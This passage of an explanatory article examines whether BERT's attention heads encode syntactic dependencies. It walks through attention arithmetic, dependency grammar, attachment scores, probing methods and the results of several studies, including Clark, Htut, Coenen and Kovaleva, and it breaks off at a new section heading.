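# Whether BERT's attention matrices encode syntax

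## Attention weights, dependency grammar and probes

BERT is a neural network for processing text that Google researchers released in October 2018. It turns each word in a passage into a list of numbers that reflects the word's context, and other programs can use these lists to answer questions, sort sentences or find names. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveys more than 150 studies of the model.

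At each layer, BERT computes an attention weight for every pair of words, which sets how much one word contributes to the updated representation of the other. A grammatical relation such as "object of this verb" also holds between a pair of words, so researchers have asked whether the weights follow the grammar. Their answers since 2019 are hard to reconcile. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, and some arises because "BERT's attention encodes syntax" can mean several different things.

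### From text to word vectors

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words are single tokens, and rarer words are split into several. The model also uses two kinds of artificial token, one to open every input and one to close each stretch of text. For each token, it adds up three learned vectors of 768 numbers, which represent the token's identity, its position in the sequence, and whether it belongs to the first or second stretch of text. The sum is the token's first word vector, so the model's input includes word order from the start.

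BERT-base, the smaller of the two published versions, then revises these vectors in 12 layers. (BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.) Each layer has an attention stage, in which every token's vector takes in information from the other tokens, and a feed-forward stage, which transforms each vector by itself. Information passes between tokens only in the attention stage, which is a good reason to look there for relations between words. Attention also makes the vectors contextual. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Masked Language Models* that the same word gets different vectors in different contexts.

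BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words of English Wikipedia and books, with no parse trees, so any grammar it has is a by-product of learning to do two other tasks. The main task was to fill in blanks. The training program picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced 80% of these with the marker [MASK] and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. The model then had to predict the original token in each picked position. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "lunch was delicious" might become "lunch was [MASK]" or "lunch was gasp". The second task was to judge whether one stretch of text followed another in the source.

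Because the blank can fall anywhere, BERT's attention runs in both directions. This matters for grammar because in a strictly left-to-right model, a verb cannot give any attention weight to an object that comes after it.

### One attention head, step by step

An attention head is the unit that computes one set of attention weights. BERT-base has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced this multi-head design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

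Each token $i$ has a current vector $h_i$. Each attention head has its own three learned matrices, which turn $h_i$ into three shorter vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. In BERT-base, each of these has 64 numbers, which is the 768 in $h_i$ divided by the 12 heads in a layer. The query is usually described as what a token seeks, the key as what it offers, and the value as what it passes on. These descriptions are only metaphors, since the matrices are set by training and no designer assigns them these roles.

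To find how much token $i$ should draw on token $j$, the attention head multiplies the query of $i$ by the key of $j$, number by number, and adds up the products. It divides this dot product by √64 = 8. A softmax then turns the scores for all $j$ into positive shares that sum to 1, and the output $o_i$ is the sum of the values in those shares:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{64})} \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

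The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from $i$ to $j$.

As an example, consider the sentence "chefs cook pasta" without the artificial tokens, with queries and keys of only four numbers, so the divisor is √4 = 2. The query of "pasta" is (2, 0, 1, 1), and the keys are (0, 1, 1, 1) for "chefs", (2, 1, 1, 1) for "cook" and (0, 2, 0, 0) for "pasta". The dot products are 2, 6 and 0, and dividing them by 2 gives 1, 3 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.718, 20.086 and 1, which add up to 23.804. Dividing each exponential by that total gives attention weights of 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042. If the values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), the output for "pasta" is (1.56, 8.86), and most of it comes from "cook".

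With queries of (1, 0, 1, 1) for "chefs" and (0, 2, 0, 0) for "cook", the same arithmetic fills in the whole attention matrix. Each row shows where one word's update comes from:

| Update of | from "chefs" | from "cook" | from "pasta" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chefs" | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| "cook" | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 |
| "pasta" | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 |

Only the rows of the matrix have to sum to 1. The matrix is also asymmetric, since the weight from "pasta" to "cook" is 0.844 and the weight from "cook" to "pasta" is 0.576. Each attention head therefore has two weights for every pair of words, and anyone who infers grammar from them has to choose a direction or use both.

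Without the division, the bottom row would have been 0.018, 0.980 and 0.002. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the numbers in queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of a dot product equals the number of terms. With 64 terms, scores of at least 8 or at most −8 would be common, the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token, and the error signal used in training would become tiny. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) leaves the divisor out of its formula, but this doesn't change the result because one can fold the divisor into the query matrix.

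The layer then joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers, multiplies that vector by another matrix and adds the result to the token's old vector. So an attention weight is a share in the update only, and the new vector also includes the old one.

Dependency grammar relates words, but BERT's attention weights relate tokens, which may be only pieces of words. Clark and colleagues convert them to word-level weights by adding up the weights to a word's pieces and averaging the weights from them. Suppose "tagliatelle" is split into two pieces. If the weights from "cook" to the pieces are 0.35 and 0.20, the weight from "cook" to the word is 0.55. If the weights from the pieces to "cook" are 0.80 and 0.60, the weight from the word to "cook" is 0.70. Clark and colleagues average the outgoing weights because each piece has its own row in the attention matrix, and each row sums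 to 1. Adding the two rows would give the word a total outgoing weight of 2, whereas averaging keeps it at 1.

### Governors and dependents

Dependency grammar describes a sentence as a set of labelled links between words, with no phrases in between. In each link one word is the governor and the other, the dependent, modifies it or fills a slot that it opens. Textbooks usually call the governor the "head", an unlucky clash with attention heads; "governor" is the term that de Marneffe and Manning use in their *Stanford typed dependencies manual* (2008). They write a relation as name(governor, dependent). "The chef cooked fresh pasta" has four:

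- det(chef, The): "The" is the determiner of "chef".
- nsubj(cooked, chef): "chef" is the nominal subject of "cooked".
- amod(pasta, fresh): "fresh" is an adjectival modifier of "pasta".
- dobj(cooked, pasta): "pasta" is the direct object of "cooked".

The verb has no governor and is the root. In *Dependency Parsing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the usual conditions for such a tree: a single root, exactly one governor for every other word, and a unique path from the root to each word. A governor may have any number of dependents, as "cooked" has two here. It is therefore simpler to look up a dependent's governor than a governor's dependents.

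The correct answers come from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with their trees. The usual one for English is the Penn Treebank. Its trees originally showed phrases, and software converts them into dependencies. The Stanford scheme of 2008 has 55 relations. Universal Dependencies, a later project that covers more than 100 languages, has 37 and labels direct objects obj instead of dobj. Some trees also differ between the schemes. In "I sat on the chair", the Stanford scheme makes "on" the governor of "chair", while Universal Dependencies makes "on" a dependent of "chair". Attention weights that matched one scheme perfectly would score lower under the other, so a low score can reflect linguists' disagreement about how to draw the trees.

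### Scores and baselines

The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the percentage of words that get the right governor. A labelled version also requires the right relation. Jurafsky and Martin score a parse of "Book me the flight through Houston" in which five of the six words have the right governor (5/6 unlabelled) but only four also have the right relation (2/3 labelled).

UUAS, the undirected version, is the percentage of the correct tree's links that a predicted tree recovers, regardless of direction. Hewitt and Manning (2019) use it in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* because their method estimates distances between words, and a distance has no direction. They turn the distances into a tree by choosing the links that connect all the words at the smallest total distance.

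The two scores can differ for the same parse. Suppose a program parses "The chef cooked fresh pasta" correctly except that it makes "fresh" a dependent of "cooked" and "pasta" a dependent of "fresh". Three of the five words have the right governor, counting the root as the governor of "cooked", so the UAS is 60%. The UUAS is 75% because it ignores direction, so the reversed link between "fresh" and "pasta" also counts, making three of the four links correct.

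That faulty parse only links each word to its neighbour. This requires no knowledge of grammar, which is why Hewitt and Manning include such a chain among their baselines. Much of English grammar can be guessed from word order, so any score needs a comparison with what order alone achieves. The right-branching baseline always takes the next word to the right as the governor, which is correct for "The", "chef" and "fresh" in the example. A more flexible positional baseline uses whatever fixed offset works best for each relation, such as one word to the right for determiners and two to the left for direct objects. It finds the governor of "pasta" in "cooked fresh pasta" but misses it in "cooked very fresh pasta". An attention head that gave all its weight to the next word would score well on determiners, so the informative part of a score is its margin over the baseline.

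### Probes

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text from the internal values of an already trained model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this setup with two functions. The model $f$ maps an input $x$ to a prediction, and $f_l(x)$ is any intermediate result, including attention weights. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a prediction of a property $z$, such as whether one word is the object of another. Researchers keep $f$ frozen while they train $g$ on annotated examples, then measure the accuracy of $g$ on new examples.

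The probe's accuracy depends on $g$ as well as on $f$, which is a long-standing problem because a powerful enough probe could learn a fair amount of grammar from the annotated examples on its own. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which only multiply each input number by a coefficient and add up the products. Others argue for whichever probe performs best, and *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) still describes the field as having no consensus. Belinkov lists controls that help, such as running the same probe on a copy of the model with random parameters. Another is to scramble the labels, so that the probe can succeed only by memorising, and subtract its score on this task from its score on the real one.

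Governors can also be predicted without training, by picking the other word with the largest weight in each word's row of an attention matrix. In the table above, this correctly picks "cook" for both "chefs" and "pasta". Because nothing is trained, the method cannot learn grammar itself, but it misses any syntax that isn't directly visible in a single attention head's weights.

### Three places to look for a direction

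Each relation may have its own direction or small subspace somewhere in the model, which is a stronger claim than that a probe succeeds. Researchers have looked for them in three quite different spaces.

In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) take an ordered pair of tokens and collect its attention weights from all 144 attention heads into a vector. They call this the pair's model-wide attention vector and use it as the input to what they call an attention probe. Each word pair is a point in a 144-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a list of coefficients, one for each head. A relation has a direction if the pairs that stand in that relation lie further along the direction than other pairs do.

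Each word vector has 768 dimensions and represents one word in its context at one layer. A relation involves two words, so any method has to combine two vectors first, usually by subtracting one from the other. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe does this with a linear map under which the squared distance between two word vectors should match the distance between the words in the parse tree.

Each of BERT-base's 144 attention heads has its own 64-dimensional query-key space. Some directions in this space might contribute to the dot product of a query and a key when one word is the subject of the other, and different directions might contribute when the two words are merely close together. The dot product adds these contributions into a single number, which the softmax converts into an attention weight. That weight is one coordinate of the model-wide attention vector.

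A result in one space does not establish the same result in another. A relation could have a clean direction among the 144 weights because six attention heads each capture part of it, even if no single head captures all of it. Conversely, one head might compare words along separate subject and object directions yet produce weights from which the two cannot be distinguished.

### Readable or used

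Coenen and colleagues say that an attention vector encodes a relation if a linear model can reliably classify the relation from that vector. This means that the relation is readable from the weights. A stronger claim is that BERT uses the relation to make its predictions. Rogers and colleagues quote an earlier probing study on this difference: "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used." *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) examines the gap between the two claims, and Belinkov attributes it to the way probing is set up. The researcher trains the probe $g$ separately, after the model $f$, so the probe's success shows a correlation between the model's numbers and the property, without involving the task that $f$ was built for.

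Every attention weight in BERT takes part in the computation, because it multiplies a value vector. But no component of BERT receives all 144 weights for a word pair together. The analyst collects them from 12 layers, and the way a probe combines them may not correspond to anything the network does. A single attention head can also mislead if its weights follow a syntactic relation faithfully but the values they multiply don't affect any prediction.

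Probes usually predict linguistic features from a model's vectors. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) does the reverse, reconstructing the vectors from linguistic features to measure how much of a vector a property accounts for. A probe might recover a syntactic relation perfectly even if that relation accounts for only a small part of the vector.

To show that a model uses an attention head, a researcher has to change its weights or switch it off and see whether the predictions change. Clark and colleagues want to know what the model has learned, and they would count a head that follows a relation as an important finding even if the model does not always use it when making predictions for a later task. That is a reasonable aim, but it leaves open whether BERT would fill in blanks any worse without the head.

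## The view that single attention heads track single relations

In the most literal version of the claim that BERT's attention encodes syntax, each syntactic relation has its own attention head. One head would link objects to their verbs and another would link determiners to their nouns, and anyone could find these links by looking up the largest attention weights, without training a probe. Researchers found something close to this for a handful of relations.

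### Whole trees from one attention matrix

The first attempts, in 2018, used translation models and aimed for complete parse trees. In *Extracting Syntactic Trees from Transformer Encoder Self-Attentions*, Mareček and Rosa (2018) took an English-to-German model, averaged the 16 attention heads in each of its six layers, and combined the layers into one matrix, from which they extracted trees for 42 sentences. They found the trees surprisingly similar to standard dependency trees but reported no scores, and averaging the heads would hide any single head that tracked one relation.

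In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) analyzed each attention head separately. They trained seven models to translate from English, each with six layers of eight attention heads. They then extracted a tree from every head for each of 1,000 English sentences in the PUD treebank, a collection of news and Wikipedia text.

Taking the strongest weight in each row doesn't guarantee a tree. Consider this made-up attention matrix for "chefs cook fresh pasta", in which a word's row holds the scores of its possible governors:

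| | "chefs" | "cook" | "fresh" | "pasta" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chefs" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| "cook" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| "fresh" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| "pasta" | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The strongest weights link "chefs" to "cook", "fresh" to "pasta", and "pasta" back to "fresh". The last two links form a loop with no connection to the rest of the sentence. A maximum spanning tree avoids this by using the set of links with the largest total weight that connects every word to the root without a loop. Attention weights don't mark a root, so Raganato and Tiedemann took the root from the treebank. Here the root is "cook", so the method ignores its row of weights.

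The algorithm starts from the strongest weights, finds the loop and breaks it where that reduces the total weight least. Moving "pasta" from "fresh" to "cook" reduces the total by 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15, while moving "fresh" from "pasta" to "cook" reduces it by 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. The algorithm therefore moves "pasta", which gives the correct tree, with a total weight of 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.35 = 1.65.

The best of the 336 attention heads Raganato and Tiedemann tested reached an unlabeled attachment score (UAS) of 38.87%. Trees from random weights averaged 10.1%, but right-branching trees scored 35.08%. Only 16 attention heads beat the right-branching trees, 15 of them by one percentage point or less, and none did in the models that translate into Estonian and Turkish. Raganato and Tiedemann concluded that every layer has at least one attention head that encodes a significant amount of syntax, but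 they also noticed that the high-scoring trees tend to link each word to the next one.

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) point out in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* that this method assumes one attention head can supply a whole tree. A head that identified every grammatical object but no other relation would therefore fail the test.

### One relation at a time

Clark and colleagues scored each relation separately. They ran BERT-base on Wall Street Journal text from the Penn Treebank, with Stanford dependencies as the correct answers. For each attention head, they took the word with the largest weight in a given word's row as the prediction, ignoring the artificial tokens. They tested each head in both directions, dependent to governor and governor to dependent, and reported the most accurate head for each relation. In their notation, 8-10 is the tenth attention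 head in layer 8.

| Relation | Attention head | Accuracy (%) | Positional baseline (%) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relations | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 8.2 |
| prep (preposition) | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 4.9 |
| pobj (object of a preposition) | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 | 41.7 |
| det (determiner) | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 | 42.6 |
| nn (noun modifying a noun) | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 0.2 |
| nsubj (subject) | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 | 13.0 |
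| amod (adjectival modifier) | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 7.3 |
| dobj (direct object) | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 | 46.8 |
| advmod (adverbial modifier) | 7-6 | 48.8 | 40.2 | 8.6 |
| aux (auxiliary verb) | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 | 9.6 |
| poss (possessor) | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 | 32.8 |
| auxpass (passive auxiliary) | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| ccomp (clause as complement) | 8-1 | 48.8 | 12.4 | 36.4 |
| mark (word opening a subordinate clause) | 8-2 | 50.7 | 14.5 | 36.2 |
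| prt (particle, as in "give up") | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 | 7.7 |

The direct-object result is the best evidence for the view. The distance between a verb and its object varies, so guessing the word at the best fixed offset is right only 40% of the time, while attention head 8-10 is right 86.8% of the time. The highest score in the table, for particles, is much weaker evidence because a particle nearly always directly follows its verb. For nouns that modify nouns, the best of 144 attention heads does no better than picking the next word.

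The results for subjects are disappointing for the view, because subjects are central to any account of English grammar and the best attention head misses two in five. The table also somewhat overstates how well attention heads do overall, since Clark and colleagues added five of the less common relations because heads do well on them. They concluded that individual heads follow particular relations but none captures dependency structure as a whole. The score for all relations together is 34.5%, only 8.2 points above the right-branching baseline.

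For every relation in the table except pobj, attention from the dependent to its governor predicts the relation better than attention in the other direction. Clark and colleagues attribute this to each dependent having only one governor.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on larger models. They used BERT-large, which has 384 attention heads, and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained longer on more text. They took the correct answers from PUD, the treebank that Raganato and Tiedemann had used, and ignored the direction of links. They also tested a copy of BERT-large with random weights.

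| Model or baseline | nsubj | obj | det | amod | advmod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (uncased) | 60.7 | 86.4 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 62.6 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned on CoLA | 59.7 | 84.2 | 96.2 | 86.4 | 63.8 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned on MNLI | 59.5 | 83.0 | 95.3 | 81.7 | 59.7 |
| RoBERTa | 50.2 | 69.3 | 74.4 | 79.3 | 58.5 |
| Positional baseline | 40.4 | 40.5 | 56.7 | 78.7 | 57.6 |
| BERT-large with random weights | 16.8 | 12.9 | 12.6 | 11.1 | 11.8 |

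The pattern matches the one in BERT-base, with wide margins for objects and determiners and narrow ones for adjectives and adverbs. The random copy shows that training produced these weights, but it is a weak baseline, because a trained attention head that had learned only to favour the next word would beat it comfortably. Word order is usually enough to link an adjective to the word it modifies. According to Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*, 99% of the adjectival modifiers in PUD come before the word they modify, at an average distance of 1.3 words.

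RoBERTa's low scores count somewhat against the view. If such models handled grammar through specialist heads, one might expect RoBERTa, which outperforms BERT on many language tasks, to have clearer specialists. Yet its best attention head for objects scores 17 points lower than BERT-large's.

Htut and colleagues also extracted whole trees with the spanning-tree method and, like Raganato and Tiedemann, found scores only slightly above the right-branching baseline. Even this small lead overstates the method's advantage, because they gave the root to the spanning trees but not to the baseline. They concluded that some heads specialize in single relations but no head captures the syntax of whole sentences.

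Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, changed little. After training on CoLA, the scores for objects and subjects fell slightly, although the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical. MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, seemed to help with clauses. The best accuracy for clauses that serve as subjects, as in "railing against trade makes sense", rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. But PUD contains only 27 such clauses, according to Universal Dependencies, so the gain is four clauses. The rise from 26.6% to 34.5% on adverbial clauses is better evidence for the effect.

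### Picking the best of many

Each of these scores is the best from 144 or 384 attention heads, and the best of many noisy results is partly luck. If a hundred people each guess 20 coin tosses, the winner will probably get about 15 right, but has no better chance than anyone else the next time. A fair test is to choose the head using one set of sentences and score it on another.

Htut and colleagues chose and scored their attention heads on the same 1,000 sentences, and so did Raganato and Tiedemann. Clark and colleagues don't describe using separate data to choose heads. Their published code, *attention analysis*, takes a training file and a development file, but its instructions don't set either aside for choosing heads. But Clark and colleagues also chose the baseline's offsets based on results, which gives the baseline some of the same advantage.

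A rough calculation shows how much luck could add. Suppose that none of BERT-large's 384 attention heads were truly better at finding objects than the positional baseline, with its 40.5%. PUD has 877 objects, according to Universal Dependencies, so chance alone would spread the measured accuracies with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.405 \times 0.595}{877}} \approx 0.017,$$

or 1.7 percentage points. The luckiest of 384 independent results lies about three standard deviations above the average, which here means about 45.5%. The actual score was 86.4%, so luck cannot explain the object specialist.

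Other margins look weaker under the same analysis. With 1,336 adjectival modifiers and a baseline of 78.7%, the luckiest attention head would score about 82% by chance, so more than half of the margin behind BERT-large's 84.0% could be luck. For the 27 clausal subjects, the baseline is 25.9% and the luckiest head would reach about 51%, so BERT-large's 48.1% is no evidence that any head specializes in this relation.

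In *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020) made the test fair by choosing attention heads on one set of text and scoring them on another. They chose heads from BERT-base using 1,000 automatically parsed sentences of European Parliament proceedings, then scored them on PUD. The chosen heads still tracked their relations on the new text. The best single head scored 84.9% for objects against a baseline of 39.2%, and 95.2% for determiners against 56.5%. The margin for adjectival modifiers was smaller but still clear, at 90.6% against 78.3%.

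For relations that don't involve whole clauses, ten annotated sentences were enough to pick attention heads that beat the positional baseline. This helps answer the objection that a probe might learn grammar from its training data, because ten sentences are too few to teach much English syntax. The syntax in these results must therefore come from BERT.

The two studies of BERT-base seem to have identified some of the same attention heads. Limisiewicz and colleagues give "Head 9 in Layer 3" as an example for adjectival modifiers and "Head 9 in Layer 7" for objects. If they number from zero, as is common in code, these are heads 4-10 and 8-10, which Clark and colleagues also found using newspaper text and a different annotation scheme.

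Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, set out to correct another way that averages can mislead. They divided the average weight that an attention head gives to a word's syntactic partners by the average weight it gives to all tokens. In a 20-token input the average weight is 0.05, so an attention head that gives 0.30 to a verb's only object has a ratio of 6. They found that a few sentences with very high ratios could lift an attention head's average above their threshold of 3 even when a significance test did not support classifying the head as syntactic. After applying the test, they still found syntactic attention heads in nearly every layer of BERT-base. Their criterion is looser than Clark and colleagues' largest-weight rule. An attention head that gave 0.30 to the object and 0.40 to some other word would meet their criterion but get the object wrong under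 the largest-weight rule.

The claim in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) that such specialists are "amply shown" is therefore well supported for a few relations. But the paper includes subjects, objects and several kinds of modifier in this claim, and the evidence is much stronger for objects than for adverbial modifiers. Researchers have also applied the method to newer models. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) finds the best attention head for each relation in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of left-to-right models, and combines these specialists into an overall UAS. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) adapts the method to relations that involve function words.

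An attention head's number identifies it only within one trained model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares models that share an architecture but started training from different random values, and finds that only some heads in the middle layers have close counterparts in the other models. Clark and colleagues found most of BERT's specialists in the middle layers. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports something similar for a simpler behaviour, attention to the previous word. In repeated training runs of small Pythia models, heads that do this emerged at about the same point in training but in different places in the model. A retrained BERT might well have an object specialist, but there is no reason to expect it to be head 8-10.

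### Which relation an attention head follows

Specialized attention heads don't always match the relations in a treebank. In "the company's profits", the Stanford scheme makes "company" the dependent of "profits", but attention head 7-6 links the possessive ending 's to "profits" instead. Clark and colleagues counted this as correct, so the 80.5% in their table includes such links. They see these mismatches as a sign that BERT did not copy a human-designed scheme.

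The allowance is sensible, since linguists also draw these trees in different ways. But it loosens the test, because a researcher who adjusts the correct answers after looking at the weights will find a better match. Limisiewicz and colleagues disclosed three adjustments. They made "is" the root of "cat is an animal", counted "there" as the subject in "there is a spoon", and attached each item in a list to the one before it. The changes raised accuracy on subjects from 70.1% to 76.0% when four attention heads were combined.

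A treebank relation can also be narrower or broader than the pattern a head tracks. In Clark and colleagues' table, head 4-10 is the best for four relations: nouns that modify nouns, adjectives, auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries. Its 42-point margin on passive auxiliaries shows that it does more than attend to the next word. Limisiewicz and colleagues found a similar overlap between adjectives, auxiliaries and determiners in multilingual BERT, where the shared heads tend to point to the main word of the phrase. This pattern is grammatical but more general than any single treebank label.

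Other attention heads cover only part of a relation. In Limisiewicz and colleagues' examples, one head finds the noun for an adjective up to two positions away, and another finds it at longer distances, as in "a stable, green economy". Objects are also divided between two heads. "One attention head per relation" is thus a fair description of determiners and a rough one of most other relations. It fits the fine-tuned models that Pande and colleagues studied even less well, since one head passed their test for eight of the nine roles they considered, including positional ones.

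### Coreference and semantic roles

Some relations between words, such as coreference, depend on meaning as well as grammar. Two expressions corefer if they refer to the same person or thing, as "the chef" and "she" might. They are often in different sentences, so looking a fixed number of words away is of little use in finding them.

Clark and colleagues tested attention heads on CoNLL-2012, a standard coreference dataset, in documents cut to 128 tokens. For each expression that refers back to something, they checked whether its main word gave its largest weight to the main word of an earlier expression for the same thing. They compared the best attention head, 5-4, with three simple methods (all figures are percentages):

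| Method | All | Pronouns | Proper names | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest other expression | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Hand-written rules | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Attention head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

The rules look for matching strings first, then matching main words, then agreement in number, gender and person. Head 5-4 comes within four points of them, which is remarkable for a component not trained for coreference. Part of its success may come from matching words of similar meaning, as Clark and colleagues suggest for nouns. That explanation fits pronouns less well, and on those 5-4 still scores 17 points higher than matching main words. A neural system built for coreference reached 83%, but it was tested on full documents and found the expressions in a different way. Like the syntactic specialists, 5-4 is the best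 of 144 heads, and Clark and colleagues don't mention using separate data to choose it.

The evidence for semantic roles is much weaker. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tested whether any attention head links a word to the participants in the situation it calls up. They used FrameNet, a database that describes words by these situations. "Sell", for instance, calls up a commercial transaction with a buyer, a seller and goods. To rule out simple attention to neighbouring tokens, they dropped sentences in which the linked words were less than two tokens apart. They also limited sentences to 12 tokens, which left 473 sentences.

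For each attention head, Kovaleva and colleagues took the largest weight between the linked words in each sentence and averaged it over all sentences. Two of the 144 attention heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both give "he" a high weight in the update of "agitated". Kovaleva and colleagues note that these averages exceed the 99th percentile for all attention heads, but in any set of 144 different numbers, one or two lie above the 99th percentile. The averages are also modest, given that an attention head that spread its weight evenly over 12 words and two artificial tokens would give each about 0.07. Kovaleva and colleagues call the result "limited evidence", and they report no positional baseline or separate test sentences.

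The study also looked for attention heads that link verbs to subjects and nouns to pronouns. The candidates were the heads that attend to the previous or next word, so the study could not determine whether they track these relations or only word position.

Unlike the other studies, Kovaleva and colleagues also switched attention heads off, replacing all of a head's weights with 1/L, where L is the input length, so that every token contributed equally. They did this in BERT models fine-tuned for seven language-understanding tasks, including paraphrase detection and sentiment analysis. Switching off either of the two frame-semantic heads did not lower accuracy on any task. On every task, switching off certain heads improved accuracy, by up to 1.2 points for a single head. Disabling the whole first layer improved it by 3.2 points on one task.

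They inferred that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on this semantic information. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that these tasks don't depend on either attention head alone. A model can often judge whether a film review is positive without working out who did what to whom. Other heads may also carry the same relation. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) suggests this explanation for a similar result in EuroLLM, a multilingual language model. The researchers picked two heads that link words to the context needed to translate them, and forced the relevant weights to values from 0.01 to 0.99. They concluded that neither head was crucial, probably because others attend to the same relations. If they are right, tests that switch off one head at a time will miss relations that several heads share.

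## The view that syntax is spread over many heads and can be read off linearly

If a syntactic relation is spread over several attention heads, it makes sense to combine their weights, as other studies have done. On this view, a relation with no head of its own may still be easy to recover by adding up weights from many heads.

### The attention probe

The best-known version of this test comes from Coenen and colleagues. Many later papers cite this work as Reif and colleagues because its versions list the authors in different orders. Coenen and colleagues converted the Penn Treebank into dependencies and kept the 30 relations with more than 5,000 examples each. They ran the sentences through BERT-base and collected the model-wide attention vector of 144 weights for every ordered pair of words.

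They trained two linear classifiers on these vectors. The first predicts whether any dependency relation holds between two words. The second takes only related pairs and predicts which relation holds. Both used L2 regularisation, which keeps the coefficients small by adding the sum of their squares to the error that training minimises. The first classifier was right on 85.8% of test pairs and the second on 71.9%.

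The 85.8% accuracy is less impressive than it looks because Coenen and colleagues used equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs. Guessing would score 50% on that data, but unrelated pairs are far more common in real text. A 20-word sentence has 380 ordered word pairs and only 19 dependency links. If the classifier were right 85.8% of the time on both kinds of pair, it would find about 16 of the links but also accept about 51 of the 361 other pairs, so three quarters of the pairs it accepted would be wrong. The experiment also does not control for distance, although related words are usually closer together than random ones.

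The 71.9% accuracy holds up better. The most common relation, prep, accounts for 17,797 of the 150,000 test pairs, so always answering "prep" would be right 11.9% of the time. Memorisation can't explain the difference either. The classifier never sees the words themselves, and it has only 30 × 145 = 4,350 coefficients, counting one constant per relation, whereas Coenen and colleagues trained it on 300,000 pairs.

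Results vary greatly between relations. In the table, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of a relation that are correct, and recall is the share of the relation's examples that the classifier finds.

| Relation | Test pairs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| prep (preposition) | 17,797 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| pobj (object of a preposition) | 17,146 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| det (determiner) | 15,322 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
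| nsubj (subject) | 14,084 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| nn (noun modifying a noun) | 11,650 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| dobj (direct object) | 7,957 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| advmod (adverbial modifier) | 6,653 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| vmod (as in "pasta *cooked* in milk") | 1,705 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| possessive (the ending 's) | 1,449 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| advcl (adverbial clause) | 1,381 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| nsubjpass (subject of a passive verb) | 1,255 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
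| number (part of a compound number) | 1,182 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| pcomp (clause after a preposition) | 957 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The five most common relations make up half of the test pairs. The classifier labels about 91% of those pairs correctly, compared with about 53% of the rest. Average recall, with every relation weighted equally, is about one half.

The low recall comes partly from the training method. Learning a rare relation only slightly reduces the total error that the classifier is trained to minimise, so low recall doesn't prove that the attention weights lack the information. But the classifier finds most possessive endings and compound numbers, which are about as rare as adverbial clauses, so rarity can't be the only cause. Those two relations nearly always join neighbouring words, whereas an adverbial clause can be long and can come before or after the main verb.

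The result for passive subjects suggests another reason. In "the chef was praised", "chef" relates to the verb much as an ordinary subject does, and the classifier may be predicting "nsubj". Coenen and colleagues don't report which relations it confuses. If that is the explanation, the attention weights encode a broader notion of subject than the treebank's, which would hardly be evidence that they don't encode syntax.

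### What it means for a relation to have a direction

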